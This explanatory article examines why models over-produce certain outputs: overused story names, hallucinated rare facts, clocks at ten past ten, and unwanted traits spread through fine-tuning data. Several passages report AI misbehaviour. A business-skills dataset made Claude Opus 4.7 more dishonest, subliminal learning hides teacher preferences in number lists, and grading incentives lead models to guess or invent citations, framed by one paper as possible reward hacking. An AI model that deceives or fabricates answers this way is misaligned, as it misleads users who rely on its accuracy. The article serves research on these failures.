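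The baseline for these ratios doesn't match the prompt, so they are weaker evidence of amplification than they seem. Many of the 78,958 stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games or American cartoons, in which the characters already have names. A request like "Write a story" leaves the name open. Suppose 4,000 of the stories answered requests that open, and 2,000 of these contained one of the 11 words. The matched baseline would then be 50%, and imitation could explain a large part of the habit. Hamilton and Mimno found that the lighthouse stories cluster in topics of generic fiction, as this explanation would require, but don't dominate any topic. Sorting the stories by how much the request left open would help show how much of the habit is imitation.

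### What could have favoured the lighthouse stories

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that later training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which are common in the training stories. A lighthouse keeper called Elias is neither, so this training would not steer models away from him.

For filtering alone to make the 3,053 stories half of what remains, training would have to suppress about 96% of the others, including many harmless ones. A small reward advantage could have the same effect. Raising the share from 3.9% to 50% multiplies the odds by 25, and under the previous section's formula for penalized reinforcement learning, a reward advantage of 0.16 does that when β = 0.05. But nobody has shown that any reward favoured these stories. In the preference pairs, the researchers counted only the chosen answers. If 8% of the rejected answers also contained the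 words, the pairs wouldn't favour them. The share in the reinforcement learning data is hard to interpret too, because that stage rewards answers the model writes during training.

Hamilton gave a different emphasis in an interview for the technology site 404 Media (Cole, 2026, *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*). Developers often train models on text from other companies' models, so the models form what Hamilton calls a family tree, with GPT-3.5 at its root. WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, contains 166 that mention "Elias", in the familiar lighthouse style. In Hamilton's account, models trained on WildChat copied the style and passed it on in the data they helped to produce.

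Names can spread this way. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes how earlier work recovered the name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" from models fine-tuned on text that Claude had written about five unrelated subjects. Claude had been using it as a default name for invented experts. But this doesn't show that Elias spread by the same route, and other names seem to have been more common in GPT-3.5's stories. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) examined 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that the names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred in GPT-3.5's. The study's prompts specified the author's background and the type of story, which may have affected the names. Even so, if Elias was uncommon in GPT-3.5's stories, something later must have made the name more common.

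The more recent default names have also varied between models. Brzozowski and Chung asked each model 30 times for biographies of fictional experts. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 66% of the answers from one Claude model released in May 2025 but in 6% from a later model in the same line. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93%. With 30 answers per model, the margin of error is up to 18 percentage points, so the large differences are real but the smaller ones may not be.

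A plausible source for an overused name is easy to find. One writer whom Brzozowski and Chung cite derives "Elara Voss", a name GPT models often use, from characters in two video games. Another traces "Dr. Thorne" to a collection of science fiction book descriptions. Each found text containing part of the name, but this doesn't show that the model would have behaved differently without that text.

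### How strong each case is

OpenAI has the better evidence about cause. It identified a reward that favoured the words, showed that they spread during training with that reward, and found them in data for the next model. Outsiders can't check any of this because the rewards, datasets and most of the underlying counts are private. OpenAI also doesn't report a comparison between two training runs that differ only in the Nerdy reward, so other changes to training may have contributed.

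The Cornell study is easier to check but further from identifying a cause. Anyone can repeat its counts, which rule out several simple explanations. But the 88.3% figure covers four models, while the data comes from only one, and nobody outside Google can say how often "Elias" appears in the data behind Gemini, the model that uses the name most. The study's suggestion that all current models probably trained on similar preference data is an assumption. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) calls the study an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. That goes too far, because Hamilton and Mimno themselves conclude that the words' frequency in the data can't explain their frequency in the output.

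The missing experiment is to retrain Olmo 3 without the 3,053 stories. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) shows what a controlled test can look like. Its researchers altered a small part of a preference dataset to teach a model an unwanted trait, then tested whether various interventions returned the trait to its level in a model trained on the unaltered data. Removing individual tokens from the training signal worked less reliably for broad traits than for narrow ones, so it may work less well on the quiet, old-fashioned mood of the lighthouse stories than on a single name.

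A retraining experiment would also need to measure how often other names appear. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that when they banned a model's usual names, new ones replaced them. If "Elara" disappeared from Olmo 3 and another name appeared in a similar share of its stories, the deleted stories would explain the choice of name but not why one name dominates.

### Why a rare name can win

Typicality bias seems to predict that "Elias" would become rarer, the opposite of what happened. It raises the reference model's probabilities to a power γ above 1, which makes rare answers rarer, and "Elias" is rare in novels, on Reddit and in pretraining data.

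One possible explanation is that the reference model for preference training is the supervised fine-tuned model, which has already learned from data added after pretraining. "Elara" and "Elias" were much more common in that data than in pretraining fiction. A name that is unusual among people can therefore be a particular model's most likely one when preference training begins. Probability is also spread across so many first names that a small lead can be enough for one to dominate. Suppose one name has 4% of the probability after fine-tuning and 48 others have 2% each. At γ = 6, the first name becomes 2⁶ = 64 times as likely as each of the others, and its share rises to 64/(64 + 48) = 57%.

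Context also matters, since "Elias" may be an unlikely name in fiction generally but a likely one for an old lighthouse keeper. Raters judge whole stories, so if they prefer a gentle, tidy tale, training will also make its usual setting and names more common, whether or not anyone likes the names. This would fit the output of the four models, which share the lighthouse but mostly use different names for the people in it. A reward for playfulness may have made goblins more common in the same way.

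Third, preference training may have had little to do with it. Olmo 3's Think branch lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues report that at this stage it was trained to imitate answers from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If those models already favoured Elara and lighthouses, Olmo 3 could have learned to favour them from those answers alone. Hamilton and Mimno tested only the finished model, but the intermediate versions are public. Giving each version the same story openings and counting the names would show whether "Elara" was already favoured before preference training.

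## Testing whether common facts displace rare ones

A model can give a lighthouse keeper in a story any name, but it makes an error when it gives a real person a likely birthday instead of the correct one. A fact that appears once among trillions of tokens changes the model's parameters very little. Because the model must still divide all of its probability among the possible next tokens, whatever the right answer doesn't get goes to common or plausible alternatives.

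Suppose only one document in a corpus gives a doctor's birthday, and the date is 12 October. That document is the matched baseline for the prompt "The doctor was born on", so the correct date has a 100% share of the baseline. If the model completes the prompt with that date only 2% of the time, it has amplified the fact's underrepresentation, because the date is much rarer in the output than in comparable data. If no document gives the birthday, there is no baseline, and a wrong answer comes from a gap in the data.

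### The singleton bound

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make some errors even if its training data contains none. They start by using the model as a classifier. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The test set is half true statements from the training distribution and half random false ones. For any model,

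error rate of the output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which ordinary pretraining keeps small. If a birthday never appears in the training data, a classifier can't distinguish the true date from a false one and misclassifies about half the statements. Doubling that rate gives an error rate close to 100% on such birthdays.

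The next step is to estimate how often a model will face a fact it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used a method of Alan Turing's that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The method estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once, called singletons. This works because an observation removed at random is missing from the rest only if it was a singleton, so the share of singletons is the chance that it would have been new.

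Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, covering 200 people once and 80 people ten times each. The statements about people mentioned only once, called singletons, make up 20% of the total. By Turing's estimate, about one in five further questions of the same kind will therefore concern somebody who isn't in the data. A model that has memorised all 280 birthdays can only guess at these, and a guess among 365 days is wrong 364 times in 365, so its overall error rate is about 20%. These errors all concern people missing from the data, and the singletons are used only to estimate how often such people come up. A real model also fails to memorise some singletons, which adds to the errors.

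The full theorem allows for chance. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of singletons, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. With s = 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.9%. With a million examples the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7%, because the third term is much larger.

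The theorem assumes that:

- the right answers follow no pattern, so a model can't infer a birthday from anything else;
- each fact has only one wording;
- the training data contains no errors;
- questions arrive in the same proportions as in the data.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data contains mistakes or states facts in several ways. Their bound applies only to calibrated models, so it doesn't make errors inevitable in a chatbot whose later training teaches it to decline to answer. For example, a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes an error, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

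Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between errors, singletons and calibration in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They treat the link as qualitative because the size of the effects varied so much with the type of model, its capacity and the data. A count of singletons can't predict a particular model's error rate to the percentage point.

Singletons don't account for every invented fact, either. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that models rarely get capital cities wrong, which fits the theory because the data repeats them often. But web pages, CVs and other papers also repeat references to published work, and models are notorious for inventing such references. The researchers suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

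### Why models keep guessing after pretraining

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns zero. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday improves the expected score. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

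They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline, while one with an 80% chance would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

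The 2026 paper tests the incentive on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers in the table can be calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
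|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but using it would lower all four models' rankings on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. When the prompts stated the scoring rules, the check improved every model's score, even with no penalty for errors. But in the no-penalty condition, Kalai and colleagues had changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined, so that result doesn't show that declining no longer lowered accuracy. A one-point penalty also favoured the check when the prompts didn't mention the penalty, so penalising errors matters even if the model isn't told about it.

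Telling the models about a large penalty for errors did not make them cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends this argument to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where declining to answer scores zero, just as a wrong answer does. It finds the argument stronger for multiple-choice tests, where a random guess has a fair chance of being right, than for open questions, where a guess helps only if the model has some relevant information. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer.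 A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest response differs.

Developers compete on many of the same leaderboards, so this incentive alone can't explain why their models differ so much. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to classify 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". GPT-5-nano wrongly gave a classification for 0.5% of the species, and Llama 3.2 3B did so for 92%. The full-sized GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-5-nano, so recognising an unanswerable question doesn't seem to require the largest model.

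### How a common fact overrides a condition in the prompt

A model can also give a wrong answer when the right one appears many times in its training data, if a similar fact appears even more often. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a Qwen chatbot to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning. It named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, because the association between Bengio and machine learning had overridden the word "African".

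To measure how much common facts displace rare ones, researchers trained language models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, so that no outside knowledge could affect the results. Each sequence had a shared part, a marker that distinguished it, and an ending. For example, the same shared part always led to ending A with marker a and to ending B with marker b. Sequences ending in A outnumbered those ending in B by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1.

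The researchers then gave the models sequences with marker b and measured how often they produced ending A. In the training data this never happens, so the matched baseline is 0% and every such answer is amplification. They divided the rate of these errors by the rate at which the models correctly produced A after marker a. The result, R, rose with the logarithm of the ratio P between the common and the rare sequences:

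R = α × log(P/P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Multiplying the ratio by a given factor always adds the same amount to R. If R were 20% at 2:1 and 40% at 10:1, it would be 60% at 50:1. The formula can only hold over a limited range, because error rates can't grow forever.

Errors also became more common when the distinguishing part of the prompt was short compared with the rest. This may explain two answers from GPT-4o about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of survival. When asked briefly about a dead cat in the box, the model correctly gave a 0% chance of finding it alive. When the prompt listed the dead cat among the other contents of the box, the model answered 50%, the correct answer for the usual version. These two answers illustrate, but don't prove, that a short word can lose its influence in a longer text.

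Surprisingly, larger models made more of these errors, in tests of models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise more strongly from common patterns and so merge rare cases into them. Formulas fitted to the random sequences also predicted error rates after fine-tuning on ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8%. However, the fine-tuning data used invented facts at known ratios, and the researchers say they can't measure the popularity of real facts as precisely.

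### What scale, reasoning and retrieval have changed

Kandpal and colleagues' *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) was an early study of the problem. "Long-tail" facts are the many facts that each appear only a few times. As *RPDR* (2026) summarises the study, even large models had trouble memorising facts that were rare in their pretraining data. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same link between frequency and accuracy in several models with public training data. Accuracy also depends on how common the name used in the question is, so a model may answer correctly about a person under one name and fail under a rarer one.

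The problem persists in larger models. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that claims in biographies by Llama 3.1 70B are much less accurate for little-known people than for well-known ones. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that scale has raised average performance but failures on rare facts remain.

For the latest models, the difficulty often seems to be recalling facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the answer and asked for the missing part. To check recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in the article's direction and two in reverse. For example, one can ask where the band Oasis played its first gig or, in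 reverse, which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without written reasoning, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts, and with it they still failed on 11% to 12%. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the least and most visited Wikipedia pages.

| Facts from | Stored | Recalled without reasoning, if stored | Stored and recalled |
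|---|---|---|---|
| The least visited fifth of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 60% |
| The most visited fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 84% |

If the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the total for rare facts would have risen only from 60% to 63%. Most of the 24-point gap therefore comes from recall.

The definitions exaggerate this contrast. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. Suppose a model passes each test 90% of the time, independently. It would pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time and all four only 66% of the time. At 80% per test, the figures would be 96% and 41%. A ten-point difference in reliability would then appear as a 3-point gap in storage and a 25-point gap in recall. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so the actual distortion is probably smaller.

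The effect of reasoning is better evidence that recall is a separate problem. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning improved recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3.

These findings don't contradict the singleton bound, because even the least visited Wikipedia pages cover relatively prominent subjects, whereas a singleton may be a birthday in one local obituary. As Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, but recall failures became more common.

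Models have also become better at declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining. When it appeared in November 2025, its developer, Artificial Analysis (2025), reported that the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, the company's *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate, with 79% right, and Gemini 4 Carbon as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Earlier in 2026, the best figures listed were 57% for accuracy and 17% for hallucination rate, although on an older version of the benchmark.

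Knowing more facts and declining to answer more often are separate improvements. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8%, close to the best, though it almost certainly stores fewer facts than the largest models. A model that declines avoids giving a false answer, but its output still omits the rare fact.

Retrieval searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, which makes it the most direct remedy for facts the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced errors. It can't help when no accessible document contains the answer, and tests that never reward declining to answer still encourage the model to guess when the search fails.

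A model may also ignore a retrieved document that contradicts a more common answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose accompanying text conflicts with what models have stored. Llama 2 7B gave the expected answer only 8.5% of the time. Because that model is small and old, the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it is a reason to check whether a model uses the documents it retrieves.

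### Running the test

The aim is to find out why a model gets a rare fact wrong. It may never have learned the fact, it may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it, or a more common fact may override it.

1. Choose a question with one right answer that doesn't change over time, and note the wrong answer the model gives.
2. Count how often an open corpus supports each answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) adds up all the names of each country, such as "U.S.A." and "the U.S.", and also counts how often two countries occur together. Searching for one exact name misses some mentions, and *LMEnt* (2025), a tool that searches for entities, finds a few more passages about rare ones. Read the passages too, since a page can mention a doctor without giving a birthday.
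3. Ask the question repeatedly at a temperature of 1 with search turned off, because lower temperatures suppress rare answers. Use several wordings, but also different names for the subject and the reverse question. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons, while reversing the question made recall worse in nearly every model.
4. Give the model a passage that contains the fact, cut off just before the answer. The passage shouldn't allow a reader to guess the answer.
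5. Repeat the question with written reasoning.
6. If the question contains a condition, such as "African", remove it and see how much the answers change.

Zhang and colleagues use the last step to detect overridden words. Suppose a model names Bengio with a probability of 30% when the prompt includes "African" and 35% when it doesn't. The log-probability changes by ln(0.30/0.35) = −0.15, so the word has almost no effect on that answer. If the word also raises the probability of an African researcher from 0.5% to 10%, the log-probability of that answer changes by ln(0.10/0.005) = 3.0. Bengio is still the more likely answer, but the model has responded to the word. Zhang and colleagues' correction chooses the plausible answer with the largest increase, so here it would pick the African researcher.

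| Support in the corpus | With the original passage | With the question alone | Likely explanation | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or very little | Wrong | Different wrong answers each time | The model never learned the fact | Retrieval, or declining |
| Some | Right | Wrong, but often right with reasoning | The model stored the fact but doesn't recall it | Reasoning or retrieval |
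| Some, but much more for a similar fact | Right | The same wrong answer, with or without the condition | The common fact overrides the rare one | A longer description of the condition, or Zhang and colleagues' correction |

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which fits the first row, but three answers are too few to be sure. Counts from an open corpus only roughly indicate how often a closed model's training data contains a fact. The other steps need only the model's answers. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of running their full set of questions on one leading model at about $500.

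## Finding correlations that the data never names

A researcher can search a corpus for a doctor's birthday because some document states it. Searching the text won't reveal an unstated correlation, such as watches usually showing ten past ten, because the captions don't mention the time. According to Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?*, most analogue watches in an ordinary image search show ten past ten, though search results are only a rough guide to what a model was trained on.

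### Watches in late 2026

Many current image generators still draw clocks at ten past ten, but a few have largely stopped. Cazzaniga tested 20 models in October 2026. When the prompt gave no time, 69% of their pictures showed all three clocks at ten past ten. When the prompt specified 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in digits, that share fell to 21%, but only 34% of the pictures showed all three times correctly. Describing the position of each hand in words worked no better, with 30% of the pictures correct.

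| Model | Clocks at ten past ten, no time requested | Pictures with all three requested times right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 |

A model's default time and its ability to draw a requested time are separate matters. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always draws ten past ten when the prompt gives no time, but it draws the requested time when there is one. Ideogram 4.5 seldom draws ten past ten, yet it never got all three requested times right. Nine pictures per model are too few to rank models with close scores.

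Older models did worse on a stricter test. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, counted a clock as correct only if both hands were within 6 degrees of the requested position, which is one minute for the minute hand. Four models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, met this standard in fewer than 1% of pictures. They had similar trouble with fractions of round objects, and when asked for a certain part of a pizza, they often drew a whole one or a conventional slice.

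### What a silent prompt leaves to the model

The probability of an output y, given a prompt x, is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where z is the unnamed feature and the sum runs over all its possible values. The first factor is how likely each value of z is, given the prompt. The second is how likely the output is, given the prompt and that value.

The prompt "a steel watch" doesn't mention a time, but the watch's hands have to point somewhere, so the model must supply one. If 80% of comparable photographs in the training data show ten past ten, a model that imitates them perfectly will show that time in 80% of its images.

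The choice of z also affects other features of the picture. Suppose 80% of the pictures show ten past ten, and the hands leave the maker's name clear on 95% of those watches and on 60% of watches showing other times. The name will then be clear in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 88% of the pictures, compared with about 60% if the times were spread evenly. Someone might notice that the name is nearly always readable without realizing that the time shown is part of the reason.

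Naming the time in the prompt should determine z, but the model can only use "2:35" if training has linked it to hand positions. If no caption gave a time, the data would contain no such link. In an earlier round of Cazzaniga's test, six pictures had the requested time written on the dial, for example in the date window, while the hands stayed at ten past ten. This is consistent with a missing link between written times and hand positions, but the test didn't establish the cause.

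Roos and colleagues define such correlations with two attributes. The target attribute is what the prompt asks for, such as a surgeon or a nurse. The bias attribute is what tends to come with it in the data, such as a man or a woman. Their measure is the share of images that follow the pairing. To calculate it, someone must first think of the bias attribute, which is usually the hard part when the correlation isn't labeled in the data.

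### When the unnamed feature is easier to recognise

In an early controlled study of such links, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) trained neural network classifiers to tell two classes of small pictures apart. In each collection of pictures, they randomly assigned half of the categories to a "positive" class and the rest to a "negative" one, then inverted a larger share of the negative pictures than of the positive ones. The labels gave only the class, so inversion was the unnamed feature.

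Suppose researchers invert 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. If the classes are the same size, 80% of the inverted pictures are negative. A classifier that always recognises the class doesn't need to use inversion, and it labels 80% of the inverted pictures negative. A classifier that recognises the class in only 60% of the pictures, and relies on inversion to label the rest, will label 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 100% = 88% of the inverted pictures negative. It therefore amplifies the correlation by eight percentage points.

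The experiments followed this pattern. Amplification appeared mainly when inversion was easier to recognise than the class, and was strong early in training, when the networks had learned little else. When the class was easier to recognise, the networks at first showed a weaker link between inversion and class than the data did.

Amplification was greater in networks with too little capacity, which had to rely on whatever was easy to detect, and it rose again in networks with a lot of capacity. Hall and colleagues suspect that the high-capacity networks used whether an image was inverted as extra evidence, which made their predictions more confident. The setting that produced the most accurate classifier did not produce the least amplification, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may get a stronger skew than necessary.

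Like the earlier study of cooks in photographs, this one concerns classifiers, so its results don't carry over directly to generators.

### How training on one subject changes answers on another

Fine-tuning can change a model's estimate of z for prompts unlike any in the new data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case that Betley and colleagues reported in December 2025, in which training a language model on outdated bird names led it to behave as if it were in the nineteenth century. Here z is the period the text seems to come from. An old bird name is more likely in a nineteenth-century text, so a model can fit the examples by making that period more probable.

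A small calculation shows how the change can spread. Suppose the log-odds that a model answers in a nineteenth-century manner are b + c for questions about birds and b for all other questions. At first c is 0 and b is −6.9, so the probability is 0.1% for every question. Training then raises the probability to 99% for questions about birds, which means b + c rises by 11.5 to 4.6. Gradient descent changes b and c equally because they have the same effect on the loss, so each rises by 5.75 and b ends at −1.15. The probability for all other questions is now 24%, although the training examples included none of them.

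If the training data also contained ordinary modern answers to other questions, those answers would keep b low, and c would have to account for the change. A narrow dataset has no such answers to keep b low.

Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, and researchers disagree about why these effects occur. Ye and colleagues list three kinds of explanation. Some researchers think the model adopts a persona that fits the examples, others attribute the effects to ordinary learning from data, and others to the geometry of the model's internal representations.

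To study the effects at scale, the researchers assembled 6,575 small datasets, each of which made a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as answering as if in the nineteenth century. When they trained five other models on the same data, 72% of the datasets increased the behaviour in all five. For the nineteenth-century behaviour, the figure was 85%. Much of the effect therefore comes from the data rather than from quirks of one model. However, the increases were often modest, and some datasets did not increase the behaviour when the researchers repeated the training.

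The problem also occurs outside experiments. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's discovery, made only after Claude Opus 4.7 was released, that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest.

The fine-tuning data has no matched baseline for a question unlike anything in it. The useful comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

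In subliminal learning, the training text contains nothing that a reader would connect with the behaviour. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same steps:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 valid ones.
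3. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the model, on these answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

The result depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned a wolf when the teacher had a preference for wolves, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

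| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT's | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

All the students were Qwen models, and the "ChatGPT" prompt merely told them that they were ChatGPT. A student trained with that prompt mentioned wolves in almost every answer it gave under the same prompt, but a tester who used Qwen's normal prompt would have found almost no mentions of them.

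Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that LoRA caused it. But later evidence shows that the effect can occur without LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports it in a small model, Pythia-160M, when all the weights were trained.

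### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument supposes that a small change Δ to those weights gives the teacher its preference. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how small changes in the weights affect the output. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

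η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The inner product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So whatever the input, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer.

A toy model has two weights, a and b, that both start at 0. Its preference for cats is a, and its tendency to write a certain number is a + b. Raising a to 1 in the teacher increases both. A student with the same starting point, trained only to match the teacher's tendency to write the number, ends up with a = b = 0.5, so it picks up half the teacher's preference for cats. In a model with a different starting point, the tendency to write the number might be b − a. The same training would give that student a = −0.5, lowering its preference for cats.

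Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that transfer requires the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this with many more pairs of models. They counted the students that showed a stronger preference for the animal than every control model trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
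|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All rows except the last are for Pythia models. When both the weights and the order differed, 5,010 students exceeded every control. The count was below about 586 in 95% of random reshufflings of the results, so the transfer is real, although usually tiny. A shared start makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

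The researchers repeated the experiment with versions of Pythia saved during pretraining to see when transfer arises. When the teacher and student came from the same point, transfer was weak for most of pretraining and then rose sharply, even though the early teachers had also learned their preference almost perfectly. Pairing versions from different points showed that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities. For example, the version from step 85,000 was better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one.

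In a second set-up, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its numbers. Teachers from step 2,000 of pretraining could pass a preference to students from late in pretraining, but almost nothing passed in the other direction. So a developer who finds no transfer between two copies of one model can't assume that the same data is harmless for another model.

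Part of the signal was simply how often the biased teacher began its answers with each number. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random to match them. In Pythia, the random lists produced 40% to 92% of the transfer. In OLMo they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must carry more of the signal in that model. Earlier studies of chat models had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect.

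### Testing for a link

Once someone suspects a correlation, they can test whether the model has learned it and whether a particular part of the data caused it.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the suspected feature.
2. Give both versions to the model, and to another model that did not train on the suspected data.
3. Search the training data for answers that show the unwanted behaviour, and count which features their prompts share.
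4. Retrain without those examples, or with counterexamples added, using several random seeds.
5. Ask the models from before and after the suspected training the same unrelated questions, under the system prompt used in training as well as under others.

In the first two steps, only the pairs in which the two answers differ carry information. If the behaviour appears only with the feature in m pairs and only without it in n pairs, the test statistic is

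(m − n) / √(m + n)

and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. With 200 pairs, of which 30 go one way and 10 the other, it is 20/√40 = 3.2.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested Tülu 3 with matched pairs. In one of the mathematics datasets used to fine-tune the model, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers use SymPy, a Python library. When the researchers added LaTeX to questions from another source without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it can't run the library and often invented wrong results.

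Another experiment shows why the second model is needed. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. A Qwen model's answers to the same questions hardly changed, so the new layout probably hadn't made the questions harder.

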